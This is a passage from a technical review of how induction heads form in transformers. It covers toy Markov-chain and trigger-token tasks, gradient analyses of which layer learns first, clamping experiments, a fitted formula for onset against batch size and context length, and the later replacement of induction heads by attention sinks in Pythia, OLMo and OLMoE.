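| 2 | 0.125 | −0.125 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 4 | 0.03125 | −0.03125 | 0 |

Odd distances help in both chains, while even distances help in one and hurt by the same amount in the other. Edelman and colleagues found this alternating pattern in real transformers too, in how strongly the first layer attends to nearby positions shortly before the second drop in loss. This is good evidence for the analysis, because the task alone gives no reason to expect the pattern.

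The analysis also fits the experiment with altered chains. When A and B always have equal chances of repeating, the first step's strong preference for the current position disappears. But the minimal model explains the plateau less well. Although the model can represent the unigram solution, it spent little or no time there in the experiments. The gradient calculation also covers only two symbols and replaces the usual cross-entropy loss with a margin loss to simplify the mathematics. Edelman and colleagues prove that two steps can reach the bigram solution, but only if the second step uses specially selected chains.

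### Shorter n-grams as near-stationary points

Varre and colleagues explain the plateaus by showing that the solutions for shorter n-grams are nearly stationary points of the loss, meaning that the gradient there is close to zero. Their result covers n-grams of any length and any number of symbols. Gradient descent takes small steps where the gradient is small, so a model that reaches the bigram solution on a trigram task should improve only very slowly at first.

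Their proof begins with the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for a single weight θ:

gradient = average of Σₛ [p_model(s) − p_true(s)] · ∂ ln p_model(s) / ∂θ.

The sum is over the possible next tokens s, and the average is over chains and sequences. The term in brackets is the model's error, and the second factor is how much a small change in the weight changes the log-probability of s.

Suppose that B has a probability of 0.9 after "A A" and 0.3 after "B A", and that the two contexts are equally common. A bigram predictor uses only the final A, so it gives B the average probability, 0.6. This is 0.3 too low after "A A" and 0.3 too high after "B A". If a small weight change affects both contexts in the same way, the errors cancel and the gradient for that change is zero. The model can improve only through a change that distinguishes "A A" from "B A".

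Varre and colleagues show that, at the bigram solution, no small change to the weights lowers the loss to first order. To use the token two positions back, a first-layer head must write that token into the residual stream and the second layer must read it. In their construction, the weights for both operations are zero, so changing either one alone has no effect. Rende and colleagues' simplified transformer showed a similar delay in learning patterns that depend on a product of small weights. A head that already attends to the previous token cannot easily supply the earlier token either, because the gradient for attending to another position is proportional to the attention that position already receives, which is almost zero.

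The argument also holds if several heads attend to the previous token, as long as no head supplies tokens from further back. In Varre and colleagues' experiment, both heads attended to the previous token on the bigram plateau. In another of their runs, on 4-grams, the plateaus in the loss matched the losses of the shorter n-gram rules.

The points are only nearly stationary because a real sequence gives imperfect estimates of the n-gram probabilities. For a solution that uses k-grams, Varre and colleagues bound the size of the gradient by terms of order

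√c · (average squared error of the k-gram counts) + T · √c · e^(−c),

where T is the sequence length and c is the scale of the attention weights. The second term shrinks very quickly as the weights grow, but the first disappears only for long sequences. The proof also simplifies the transformer. The first layer attends by position alone, the second layer can copy only the original tokens, and each head's output has its own space in the residual stream. Varre and colleagues outline how to relax some of these restrictions.

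The theorem identifies points where training would slow down, but does not prove that training reaches them or in what order. Under some further assumptions, a predictor that matches only the token two positions back is also near-stationary, so the theorem alone does not explain why models learn one partial solution before another.

Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, link the learning stages to how much each pattern improves prediction. In their task, the next token depends on three groups of earlier positions with different strengths. The rules are the same for all sequences, so the model can store them in its weights and needs only one attention layer. All the heads first attended mainly to the strongest group, and then individual heads moved to the weaker ones. When all three groups were equally strong,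 the model learned one group first and the other two together, so there were two stages instead of three. Such stages therefore don't require in-context counting or induction heads, but they are most distinct when some patterns are much more useful than others.

### Leaving the unigram plateau

A separate analysis is needed to explain how a model escapes. Gibson and colleagues provide one for the step from unigrams to bigrams, using a transformer they simplified to a handful of parameters. Two of these drive the change. δ measures how strongly the first layer attends to the previous token, and β measures how strongly the second layer matches the current token with what the first layer supplies. On the unigram plateau both are close to zero, and they grow at the rates

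dβ/dt ≈ I · H_N / (3N) and dδ/dt ≈ F / (3N).

N is the sequence length, and H_N is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, which grows roughly as ln N. I and F are positive constants that depend on the distribution of chains. The rates shrink towards zero as sequences get longer, which agrees with Varre and colleagues' result for infinite length. Because they are never exactly zero, the model can make progress without a random fluctuation. Once β and δ are large enough, the softmax makes further progress much faster, and the loss drops suddenly.

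The two constants come from weak statistical patterns in the data. F is positive because chains are slightly more likely than chance to return to a symbol after two steps. The token before the current one therefore weakly predicts the next one, even for a model that cannot match anything yet. When Gibson and colleagues removed this correlation by resampling the second-to-last token, δ at first grew with the square of training time rather than linearly, because it now depended on β growing first.

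In this model, the unigram solution helps to start the induction circuit, so it is not only a distraction. The clue acts mainly through a path that carries the first layer's average directly to the output. This path is part of the unigram solution and has no role in the finished bigram circuit, but it provides most of the early push towards previous-token attention. This is compatible with Edelman and colleagues' finding that chains without a unigram signal are faster to learn, because a component can help in one setting without being necessary in another.

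The analysis predicts that the plateau should lengthen in proportion to N / H_N when the model is scored only on the last token. Going from 100 to 1,000 tokens would make it nearly seven times as long. Gibson and colleagues confirmed this scaling in their simplified model and in an ordinary two-layer transformer without the first MLP, using stochastic gradient descent with momentum, in which each update carries over part of the previous ones. The theory does not capture the effects of more sophisticated optimisers and position encodings.

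### What carries over to natural language

The mechanism is the finding that carries over best to language models. Statistical induction heads have the same two parts as the induction circuits in language models, and one-layer models normally develop neither. The order of in-context counting may also carry over, since the Pythia models, when tested on artificial text, showed signs of using in-context unigrams earlier in training than in-context bigrams.

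The training stages in the Markov experiments correspond less neatly to those in language models. A language model can reduce its loss by memorising corpus statistics, and its predictions follow longer and longer corpus n-grams before induction heads form. It therefore need not plateau at in-context unigrams, and Olsson and colleagues' loss curves flatten gradually before the bump. The Markov experiments therefore do not show that in-context unigrams delay induction heads in language models. Edelman and colleagues leave open how far their findings extend to natural language.

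The solution a model learns also depends on the number of distinct chains in its training data. In their task, the supply of new chains is unlimited, so models cannot memorise them. Gibson and colleagues instead trained models on fixed sets of chains. With fewer than about 94 chains, the models learned to recognise which chain a sequence came from and recall its transition table, without forming an induction head. With between 94 and roughly 7,000 chains, the models formed an induction head first but switched to recalling tables after enough training. Only above that range did the induction solution appear to last indefinitely.

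The lower threshold depends on which solution develops faster. Slowing the growth of previous-token attention roughly doubled the threshold, and giving the model the chain's identity raised it about tenfold. The exact numbers apply only to this task and model, but competition between solutions could also matter for language, where documents share many regularities but also contain names and phrases that a model must learn from context. A task with trigger tokens, which mixes a fixed corpus bigram table with in-context copying, is closer to language in this respect.

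Bigrams also repeat much less often in natural language than in these Markov chains. In a chain with two or three symbols, every bigram occurs many times in 100 tokens, whereas most word pairs in a document occur once. Aoyama and colleagues found that the frequency and reliability of repeated bigrams strongly affect whether induction heads form.

Varre and colleagues' condition for a stationary point applies to any next-token predictor that makes the best use of part of the context, provided that small weight changes do not let it use the rest, whether or not the data come from a Markov chain. A language model that had learned corpus bigrams perfectly could in principle meet this condition. But Varre and colleagues verified it only for in-context n-grams in a simplified transformer, and the corpus n-gram stages of real language models overlap, with no long plateaus between them.

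## Which part of the induction circuit is learned first

In the small language model that Hoogland and colleagues studied, first-layer heads began to attend more strongly to the previous token about 2,000 steps before the second-layer induction heads appeared. Edelman and colleagues' gradient calculation for Markov chains gives the opposite order, with the second layer starting to compare tokens before the gradient pushes the first layer to attend to the previous token. Other work on artificial tasks agrees with that calculation. But these studies differ in what they measured and in which behaviors lower the loss on their training data, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

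### A task with fixed bigrams and trigger tokens

In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) designed a task that needs both corpus statistics and copying from context. They generated random sequences of 256 characters using a bigram table from a small collection of Shakespeare's text, with 65 distinct characters. In each sequence, the characters that follow a few "trigger" characters don't come from the table. Instead, each trigger gets a random output character, which follows it every time it appears in that sequence. For example, "q" might follow every "a" in one sequence, and "m" might follow every "a" in the next. The model can predict what follows an ordinary character from memory, but to predict what follows a trigger, it must find an earlier occurrence of the trigger and copy the character that came next.

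A two-layer transformer with one head per layer predicted the repeated outputs with more than 99 percent accuracy when all sequences had the same triggers, and with 95 percent when the triggers varied. A one-layer model reached about 55 percent. With fixed triggers, the induction head responded only to the triggers, so its weights had memorised them. With varying triggers, it responded to any repeated character, and the model often copied the earlier continuation if the bigram table made that continuation improbable, which is a sign that the character before it was a trigger.

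To follow the order of learning, Bietti and colleagues simplified the network so that each step depends on a single matrix. They left the embeddings and several other weights at random values and trained only four matrices.

| Trained matrix | What it needs to store |
|---|---|
| Second-layer output | each attended character → a prediction of that character |
| Second-layer query-key | each trigger → positions where the first layer wrote that trigger |
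| First-layer query-key | each position → the position before it |
| Feed-forward | each character → its usual successors |

Random vectors with many dimensions are almost perpendicular to each other, so one matrix can store many such pairs as a sum:

W = Σ αᵢⱼ · vⱼuᵢᵀ.

Multiplying W by an input vector uᵢ returns mainly the vectors vⱼ paired with uᵢ, each weighted by its strength αᵢⱼ. The researchers could therefore test a matrix by checking, for each input, whether the correct partner gave the strongest response. This recall score depends only on that matrix, whereas an attention pattern in the second layer also depends on the first layer's output.

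When all four matrices trained together, the feed-forward matrix approached the bigram table early in training. The current character is already in the vector at its position and predicts the next one well, while the untrained attention layers add mostly noise. The output matrix also improved quickly, but this only slightly improved predictions after triggers. Accurate copying took longer, probably because the two query-key matrices learned more slowly.

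Bietti and colleagues then removed the feed-forward matrix, trained the model only on predictions after repeated triggers, and froze some of the matrices for the first 300 iterations. The output matrix learned the right associations even with both query-key matrices frozen at random values, but the query-key matrices learned nothing while the output matrix was frozen. When one query-key matrix was frozen and the other trained, the second-layer matrix learned more easily than the first-layer one. Training both together seemed to help, so neither has to finish learning before the other starts.

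### Why learning starts at the output

At the start of training, both layers spread their attention almost evenly, so the second layer receives an average of the whole text. Consider a sequence that ends with the second occurrence of its trigger. The correct answer must already be in the text, because it followed the trigger the first time, while any other character is there only by chance. Across many sequences, the text therefore contains the answer more often than it contains other characters. With a vocabulary of N characters, sequences of length T and a learning rate of η, the first gradient step links each attended character to a prediction of itself with a strength of about

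η / (N · T).

Links to other characters are weaker by a factor of order N. The model's predictions are still nearly random because it can't yet distinguish the answer from the rest of the text. But attending to the answer would now raise the answer's probability, so the second-layer query-key matrix gets a useful gradient.

That matrix also needs information about the answer's position, and even an untrained first layer provides some. Suppose the trigger occurs at positions 49 and 100, and the answer is at position 50. The first layer writes an average of all characters so far, so the trigger makes up 1/50, or 2 percent, of its output at position 50. Averaged over all 100 positions, the trigger's share is only about 0.7 percent. The second layer can therefore learn to attend to positions where the current character makes up a larger share of the first layer's output. Once it does, the first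 layer can lower the loss by attending to the previous position, which increases the trigger's share at position 50.

The first layer can't easily learn where to attend before the second layer learns to compare tokens because, as in Edelman and colleagues' minimal model, it hardly matters where the first layer attends until then.

Bietti and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting with unlimited data, that three gradient steps, one on each matrix in this order, can produce the circuit. The proof fixes the order in advance, so it shows only that this order works. The freezing experiments are better evidence that ordinary training must follow it.

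They also found that the first-layer matrix learned to attend to the previous position much sooner for the first 64 positions than for later ones, probably because the circuit needs only the first occurrence of each trigger, which usually comes early. Hoogland and colleagues measured previous-token attention only at the last position of each sequence, so their score would have risen late if their model developed in the same way.

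### Three parameters and the length of the context

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* proves a similar order for simultaneous training, in an even simpler model. The context contains N pairs of an item and a label, followed by one of the items again, and the model must give that item's label. The three quantities that make up the induction head are:

- α, the first layer's attention from each label to the item before it
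- β, the second layer's match between the final item and the items that the first layer retrieved
- γ, the strength with which the attended label reaches the output

All three start at zero, and each counts as having emerged when it reaches 1/2. γ provably emerges first, then β, then α. For long contexts, γ takes time proportional to N to emerge, while β and α take time proportional to N². Doubling the number of pairs therefore roughly quadruples the time until the whole induction head has formed.

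These rates arise because the attention layers start untrained. The second layer initially returns an average in which the correct label makes up only about 1/(2N), so γ receives a gradient proportional to 1/N. The first layer's average also dilutes the signal for β, reducing its gradient to order 1/N². α emerges last but then grows quickly because the model has already learned β and γ.

The proof assumes that only these three parameters can change, that all input vectors are perpendicular and that the final item always comes from the last pair. Experiments with the simplified model confirmed the quadratic growth. Gibson and colleagues found that the plateau for Markov chains lengthens more slowly, roughly as N / ln N for a sequence of N tokens. The growth rates probably differ because a longer Markov sequence contains more useful repetitions of the current symbol, while a longer list of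 pairs still contains only one relevant pair.

### Clamping parts of the circuit during training

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* introduces clamping, which supplies a working part of the circuit instead of withholding one, as freezing a matrix at random values does. At every training step, the researchers replace a chosen component's output with the value it would have in a perfect circuit, while the rest of the network continues to learn. This shows which unfinished parts slow the learning of the others.

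A toy calculation explains how to interpret the results. Suppose a model must learn three numbers whose product should equal a target, with the loss

½ · (target − a · b · c)².

If all three numbers start close to zero, the loss stays on a plateau before it suddenly drops. Products of small weights delayed learning in Rende and colleagues' simplified transformer for the same reason. If b and c already have their final values, the error in a shrinks smoothly from the start. A plateau that remains after clamping therefore suggests that at least two of the unclamped parts still depend on each other.

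The researchers used a two-layer attention-only transformer. Each sequence contains two labeled images of handwritten characters, then a third image from one of the same two classes. The labels change at random between sequences, so the model has to find the matching image and copy its label. For the clamping experiments, the researchers kept only one second-layer head.

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Loss during training |
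|---|---|---|
| nothing | the whole circuit | plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| previous-token attention | everything else | similar plateau and drop |
| the first layer's full computation | matching and copying | sharper drop, about 75,000 iterations |
| copying | the first layer and matching | short plateau, then a drop of about 50,000 iterations |
| the first layer and copying | matching | close to a smooth decline |
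| the first layer and matching | copying | smooth decline |

In these results, the circuit has three interacting parts: the first layer retrieves the previous token, and the second layer does the matching and copies the label to the output. Copying contributed to the plateau, though earlier accounts had often treated it as easy. Copying corresponds to the output matrix in Bietti and colleagues' model and to γ in the three-parameter model.

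Perfect previous-token attention had little effect on the shape of the loss curve, so the time needed to learn that pattern does not fully explain the plateau. The first layer must also write the previous token into the residual stream in a form that the second layer can read. When the researchers supplied the full first-layer computation, they also kept its output separate from the original token, which made the second layer's task easier and may account for some of the faster learning.

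Which part is learned slowest depends on the data. Adding more classes of images delayed matching but not copying, while adding more labels delayed copying but not matching. Bietti and colleagues similarly found that using fewer triggers, or only rare ones, seemed to slow learning of the output matrix, while varying the triggers between sequences seemed to slow learning of the query-key matrices.

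In a language model with 127 million parameters, the previous-token heads may be a greater obstacle to learning the circuit than the induction heads. Fittschen and colleagues found that transplanting the first layer and two previous-token heads from a trained model gave 64 percent of the benefit of transplanting everything except the embeddings and output layer. Transplanting the first layer and four induction heads gave 39 percent. They transplanted all of the heads' weights, so their experiment is most comparable to clamping the full first-layer computation.

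Neither kind of experiment directly shows the order in which the parts are normally learned, because a part can delay the others without being learned last.

### Changes in attention that the loss curve hides

Attention can improve substantially before the loss does. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer transformer to read 16 numbers and then output the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. The share of attention on the numbers needed for each sum rose from near zero to about 0.8 over training, and much of the increase came between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was barely falling.

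They then changed the attention to test whether it controlled the plateau's length. Multiplying attention to the correct positions by 10 from the start sped up learning, while multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 slowed learning. Starting with trained attention weights and embeddings removed the plateau, but starting with a trained MLP or with trained embeddings and a trained output layer did not. Attention was therefore the bottleneck in this task. The task needs only one attention layer, so it can't show which layer of an induction circuit is learned first.

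In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) study the previous-token head on its own. They train a single attention layer to output the previous token at each position. Their Bayesian theory describes attention as a mixture of two patterns, one spread evenly over the text and one focused on the previous token. They use it to calculate which mixture is most probable for a given number of training sequences.

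With ordinary softmax attention, even attention and previous-token attention correspond to competing solutions. In the main example, the most probable solution jumps from even to previous-token attention at about 300 training sequences. This is a first-order transition, like the freezing of water. Linear attention, which omits the softmax, first develops even attention through a continuous, second-order transition and then shifts gradually towards the previous token. Networks trained with Adam, a standard optimiser, closely matched both predictions.

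Lavie and colleagues conclude that the softmax transition gives no advance signal, but they compare networks trained on different amounts of data, not successive checkpoints of one network. The result is therefore compatible with both gradual changes during a single run and the sudden drop in loss that Gopalani and Hu saw during training with linear attention. The setup used by Lavie and colleagues is also relevant to the order of learning, because the pattern for retrieving the previous token can form without a second layer when the task directly rewards that retrieval.

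### A harder task with several circuits

A standard induction head can answer only if the answer is in the context. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) studied a setup where it is not. Three tasks assign labels to the same 64 items. The model sees four items labeled under one of the tasks, then a new item, and must work out which task applies in order to label it. A two-layer model with one head per layer developed three circuits in succession.

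| Circuit | Accuracy | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 30–40 percent | the new item attends to itself | the new item attends to itself |
| Partial context | about 75 percent | the new item attends to the labels | the new item attends to itself |
| Full context | 100 percent | each label attends to its item | the new item attends to the labels |

The middle circuit improves accuracy without knowing which label belongs to which item. Minegishi and colleagues explain this with two tasks, K items and K labels, where no two items share a label within a task and no item keeps its label between tasks. The new item then has two possible labels. If one of them is already in the context, it belongs to another item, so the other must be correct. This happens with probability 4 / (K − 1), and the model otherwise guesses, which gives an accuracy of

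1/2 + 2 / (K − 1).

The formula gives 79 percent for 8 items and 56 percent for 32, and trained models restricted to this circuit matched it closely. The advantage shrinks as K grows, which also helps explain why models with 128 or 256 items skipped the middle stage in the main task.

The first layer thus began to use the labels while the second layer still ignored them, then switched to joining labels with their items as the second layer took over attending to the labels. There is no single answer to which layer learns first when a layer takes part in several circuits. Giving each layer two heads made accuracy rise more smoothly, though the attention measurements still showed distinct changes.

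### Weights, attention patterns and the apparent conflict

The prefix-matching score can't show the second layer learning first, because it depends on both layers. In the earlier example, the trigger is at positions 49 and 100. Suppose the second-layer weights give an attention logit of 5 to any position where the first layer has written only the trigger. With a perfect previous-token head, position 50 receives about 60 percent of the attention. With an untrained first layer, the trigger makes up only 2 percent of what is written at position 50, so the logit is 0.1 and the position receives about 1 percent. The second-layer weights are the same in both cases, but a researcher looking at attention would see an induction head only in the first.

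In *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, Reddy (2023) measured attention patterns in a two-layer network trained on a toy task, which was to label an item using eight labelled examples in its context. The network first learned to choose any label from the context, which raised its chance of being right from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8, and the second layer began to attend to labels in general. Then, at the sudden transition, the first layer's attention to the preceding item and the second layer's attention to the correct label rose together. The three-parameter model describes the same three operations, but its weights emerge one after another.

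Weight measurements in the language model also weaken the case that the first layer's part of the circuit is learned strictly before the second's. The heads that later formed the induction circuit began to compose during the n-gram stage, but the composition score combines weights from both layers, so it can't show which layer changed first. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, the early rise in susceptibilities began at about the same step in both layers, so it doesn't show which came first either.

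The difference in measurement therefore explains much of the conflict, but probably not all of it. In natural language, attention to the previous token is useful even without induction, because it helps to predict trigrams and longer phrases. In the small language model, the heads that later became previous-token heads did help with simple n-grams. In Bietti and colleagues' task, the character before the current one is useful only for copying, so the first layer has to learn after the second. Markov chains fall in between, because the weak two-step correlation that Gibson and colleagues identified helps the first layer start learning early.

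Previous-token attention may therefore develop earlier in language models than in the toy tasks, which would not contradict the gradient arguments. Researchers could test this by separately freezing the first-layer attention weights and the second-layer matching weights of a small language model, as Bietti and colleagues did in their simplified network.

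## When induction heads form, and whether the same heads last

A longer context delays the induction circuit in the toy tasks but usually makes it form earlier in language models. Aoyama and colleagues measured the effects of context length, repetition and batch size (the number of sequences a model reads before each weight update) in language models. Most of their models had two layers and 50 million parameters, and the others had 125 or 350 million. They trained each model from scratch on 1 billion tokens, which came from English web pages in the main experiments.

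### What moves the onset and what changes the slope

For each model, the researchers tracked the highest prefix-matching score of any head and fitted three straight segments to the curve: a flat start, a rise and a plateau. The onset is where the rise begins, and the slope of the rise measures how quickly induction heads strengthen.

| Change in training | Onset, counted in updates | Slope of the rise |
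|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | earlier | no clear effect |
| Longer contexts | earlier | steeper |
| More text with repeated bigrams | no significant effect | steeper |

Batch size ranged from 4 to 512 sequences when contexts were 1,024 tokens long, and context length ranged from 4 to 2,048 tokens when batches had 16 sequences. No induction heads formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer.

Longer stretches of text also contain more repeated bigrams, so these runs cannot separate the effect of length from that of repetition. To isolate repetition, the researchers held batch size and context length fixed and selected natural passages to vary the share that contained at least one repeated bigram. A larger share made the rise steeper and the final score higher. When only 30 percent of the passages contained a repeat, no induction heads formed. Repetition had no significant effect on when the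 rise began, but the correlation was −0.64 across a handful of models, so more repetition may still make it begin somewhat earlier.

Aoyama and colleagues conclude that the onset of induction head formation depends on the number of tokens per update, and the slope depends on how often bigrams repeat in the training data.

### A formula for the onset

They fitted the onset with

updates = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62),

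where each update uses B sequences of C tokens. The Pythia models trained with 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. Here e^13.26 is about 574,000, 1,024^0.37 is about 13 and 2,048^0.62 is about 113, so the formula gives

574,000 / (13 · 113) ≈ 390 updates.

Each update covers 2.1 million tokens, so the onset comes at about 0.8 billion tokens. That is earlier than the 2.5 to 5 billion tokens that Olsson and colleagues reported, but the onset marks only the start of the rise. Xu's measurements of Pythia 1B fit this timing. The head that eventually became the model's top induction head paid less attention to the correct token than its baseline at step 256, and almost four times the baseline at step 512. Pythia 1B is one of the 35 models used to derive the formula, however, so this is not an independent check.

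When the batch size is doubled, induction heads begin to form after 23 percent fewer updates, but the model has read 55 percent more tokens by then. When the context length is doubled, they begin to form after 35 percent fewer updates and 30 percent more tokens. Larger batches therefore speed up induction if training time is measured in updates, but slow it down if it is measured in tokens.

For six settings, the researchers repeated the training with three random seeds. The table compares the average onset with the formula's prediction.

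| Sequences per update | Tokens per sequence | Observed updates | Predicted updates | Observed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 15,600 | 21 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,700 | 6,600 | 28 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,200 | 2,800 | 53 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,900 | 1,800 | 94 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 1,300 | 127 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 780 | 426 million |

The predictions are within 40 percent of the observations, across a 25-fold range in the number of updates. The benefit of larger updates shrinks as they grow. Going from 16 to 128 sequences cut the number of updates by more than two-thirds, but going from 128 to 512 cut it by only a sixth. The gain from increasing the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens was also small. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that very long contexts could delay induction, because the head must find the relevant token among more candidates.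 That would be the same effect as in the toy tasks, where nothing offsets it.

### How far the formula can be trusted

The paper reports a correlation of .986 between the predicted and observed number of tokens at the onset, which overstates the formula's accuracy. The number of tokens is the number of updates multiplied by B and C, so the prediction and the observation both include B × C, which varies from about 500 to 2 million across the models. Even a poor prediction of the updates would therefore produce a high correlation. A stricter test fitted the formula to four-fifths of the models and predicted the updates for the rest. The formula explained 77 to 93 percent of the variance, depending on the split, which is still a good result for two variables.

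Model size made no detectable difference to when induction heads formed. Adding it to the formula gave an exponent of −0.003 (p = .966). The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.130 to 0.125, so the onset could still differ by almost a factor of two between the smallest model (50 million parameters) and the largest (6.9 billion). All the models above 350 million parameters are also Pythia models with the same batch size and context length.

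In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) also found that induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion training tokens in most of the Pythia models they examined, which ranged from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

The formula also leaves out the learning rate. Every run covered 1 billion tokens, and the learning rate rose over the first 1 percent of updates. With 1,024-token contexts, this warm-up lasted about 2,400 updates for batches of 4 sequences and about 20 for batches of 512. The longer warm-up could account for some of the delay with small batches.

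The formula can be far off for other kinds of transformer. Hoogland and colleagues trained their small attention-only model on 100 sequences of 1,024 tokens per step, for which the formula predicts an onset at about step 1,400. The model's prefix-matching scores didn't start rising until about step 8,500. Its small size, small vocabulary or lack of MLPs might explain the difference.

Earlier formation of induction heads does not always lead to a lower final loss. With contexts of 1,024 tokens, larger batches made the heads form earlier, but the final loss on new text was lowest with batches of 64 and rose again beyond that. The total amount of text was fixed, so very large batches left the model with few updates.

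### How much repetition induction heads need

To find out how much repetition is enough, Aoyama and colleagues defined two measures. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same context. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. Take the sequence

A B C D E F A B E F.

The last four tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 4/10. The second A leads to B again, and the second E leads to F again. The second B leads to E instead of C, and the second F has no successor, so the reliability is 2/4.

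The researchers generated text from the bigram table of natural English, with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens and contexts of 64, and imposed chosen values of both measures on the second half of each sequence. They trained 60 models on different combinations. Induction heads formed roughly where

reliability > 0.156 / frequency^0.378.

For induction heads to form, the reliability must exceed about 0.20 if half of the tokens are repeats, 0.37 if a tenth are, and 0.89 if one in a hundred is. This boundary is approximate because it marks where the predicted prefix-matching score is 0.5. Induction heads also formed slightly below it, when a tenth of the tokens were repeats and the reliability was 0.3.

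Reliability affects whether induction heads form more than frequency does. With a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, 9 percent of the tokens lead into a repeated bigram, and induction heads form. With the two values swapped, the percentage is the same, but induction heads do not form. Apparently, a rule that seldom applies but is usually right is easier to learn than one that applies often but is usually wrong.

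These thresholds do not carry over directly to natural text. In 64-token passages from the researchers' web corpus, the average frequency is 0.17 and the average reliability is 0.07. The fitted boundary would require a reliability of about 0.30, yet induction heads formed in models trained on such passages. One likely reason is that individual passages differ widely from these averages. A list or a page of code may repeat itself very reliably while most prose does not, whereas the artificial text had the same repetition rates everywhere. Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether uniform rates are a sensible imitation of language.

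They also replaced the English bigram table with invented ones. When the table made each token independent of the one before, no head reached a high prefix-matching score, even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9. Some of these models still completed repeated sequences well, possibly through a different mechanism. Near the boundary, induction heads formed only when the table also had a few very common tokens and groups of tokens with similar successors, as language does.

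*Mechanistic Data Attribution* provides causal evidence from natural text. It uses gradients to estimate how much each training sample promotes a particular head. The samples that most promoted induction heads were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX, database records and meaningless strings of repeated characters. In retrained Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, removing at most 10 percent of the samples, chosen by this method, delayed or weakened the induction heads' rise, and duplicating such samples sped it up. Removing or duplicating random samples had little effect. The heads eventually reached similar scores whether the chosen samples were removed or duplicated, so the most repetitive text seems to affect how fast induction heads form more than whether they form.

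### Induction heads and attention sinks in three larger models

A curve of the highest score in a model does not show whether the same head has that score throughout training. Xu followed individual heads in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which each use about 1 billion parameters per token. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so it activates only some of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Pythia 1B was trained on The Pile. According to Xu, OLMo 1B and OLMoE were trained on DCLM, a corpus of filtered web text.

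Each test sequence has 256 random tokens, including a pair "A B", and ends with another "A". Xu divided each head's attention to the "B" by its average attention to other positions, and counted the head as an induction head if the ratio was at least 50. Similar ratios identify previous-token heads and attention sinks, which are heads that attend mostly to the first token of the text, regardless of what that token is. Because attention weights add up to 1, a head with nothing useful to copy still has to attend somewhere.

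| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the whole training run | 300 billion | 3,048 billion | 5,117 billion |
| Earliest checkpoint examined | 0.002 billion | 2 billion | 20 billion |
| At least 3 induction heads | 6 billion | 23 billion | 20 billion |
| At least 30 previous-token heads | 6 billion | 117 billion | 20 billion |
| At least half of all heads are sinks | 300 billion | 264 billion | 419 billion |

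Pythia had three induction heads after 2.1 percent of training, OLMo after 0.8 percent and OLMoE after 0.4 percent. Xu reports that the first strong previous-token heads also formed within about 2 percent of training in each model, though OLMo did not have 30 of them until nearly 4 percent.

Attention sinks became common much later. In OLMo, they made up 7 percent of the heads at 117 billion tokens and 70 percent at the next checkpoint, 264 billion. In OLMoE, their share grew gradually from 3.5 percent at 20 billion tokens to 76 percent at the end. Xu therefore argues that the "induction phase transition" and the spread of attention sinks are separate events, with token counts that differ by a factor of 10 to 20 in the two DCLM models.

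The evidence that induction heads form before sinks is clearest in OLMo, where sinks were nearly absent when three induction heads had formed. In OLMoE, the earliest checkpoint already had a few sinks and several induction heads, so it is unclear which came first. The tenfold to twentyfold gap is between the appearance of three induction heads and the conversion of half the network, a much more demanding milestone. In Pythia, induction heads and the first substantial group of sinks appeared at the same checkpoint.

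The early dates for induction are also only upper limits. Each update used about 2 million tokens in OLMo and about 4 million in OLMoE. At those sizes, Aoyama and colleagues' formula would put the onset at roughly 1 billion tokens, before the first available checkpoint of either model. Xu's panel can therefore show that induction heads exist early, but not how abruptly they formed in OLMo and OLMoE.

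### What becomes of the early induction heads

To compare the early and final induction heads, Xu took the heads that passed the test at the first checkpoint where any head did, and measured their Jaccard overlap with the final set:

overlap = heads in both sets / heads in at least one set.

The overlap was 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. It stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when Xu varied the threshold from 30 to 100.

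The overlap can be as low as one-third even when most of the final heads formed early. Suppose that five heads pass early, three pass at the end, and two belong to both sets. Six heads then appear in at least one set, so the overlap is 2/6, although two of the three final heads were there from the start. The low overlap is therefore consistent with Xu's finding that most of the final heads had appeared within about 2 percent of training. It is low partly because some early heads later dropped out.

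OLMo lost no induction heads. One head passed at first and two more passed later, so the overlap is 1/3. So only Pythia and OLMoE show replacement. Some of the heads they lost had been among the strongest. Two OLMoE heads attended to the correct token at about 160 times the baseline at the first checkpoint, but at no more than 3 times by the end.

Some of the lost heads turned into attention sinks. Xu removed a group of three such heads from Pythia at two points in training. Removing them soon after they formed lowered the share of correct predictions on the test sequences by 10.2 percentage points. Removing them at the end of training had no harmful effect, so they no longer contributed to induction by then.

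Other heads kept contributing after losing their induction pattern. OLMoE's two strongest early induction heads became duplicate-token heads, which attend to the earlier copy of the current token rather than the token after it. Removing one of them at the end of training still lowered performance by 3.1 percentage points, far more than removing random heads from the same layer. Removing a third head, which had been a duplicate-token head throughout training, had about as large an effect.

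Xu interprets this as a change of role within the induction circuit. In the standard circuit, no head attends to the earlier copy, but one does in the position-based circuit that Olsson and colleagues suspected in GPT-2. OLMoE may use a similar mechanism, though Xu did not trace the connections between these heads.

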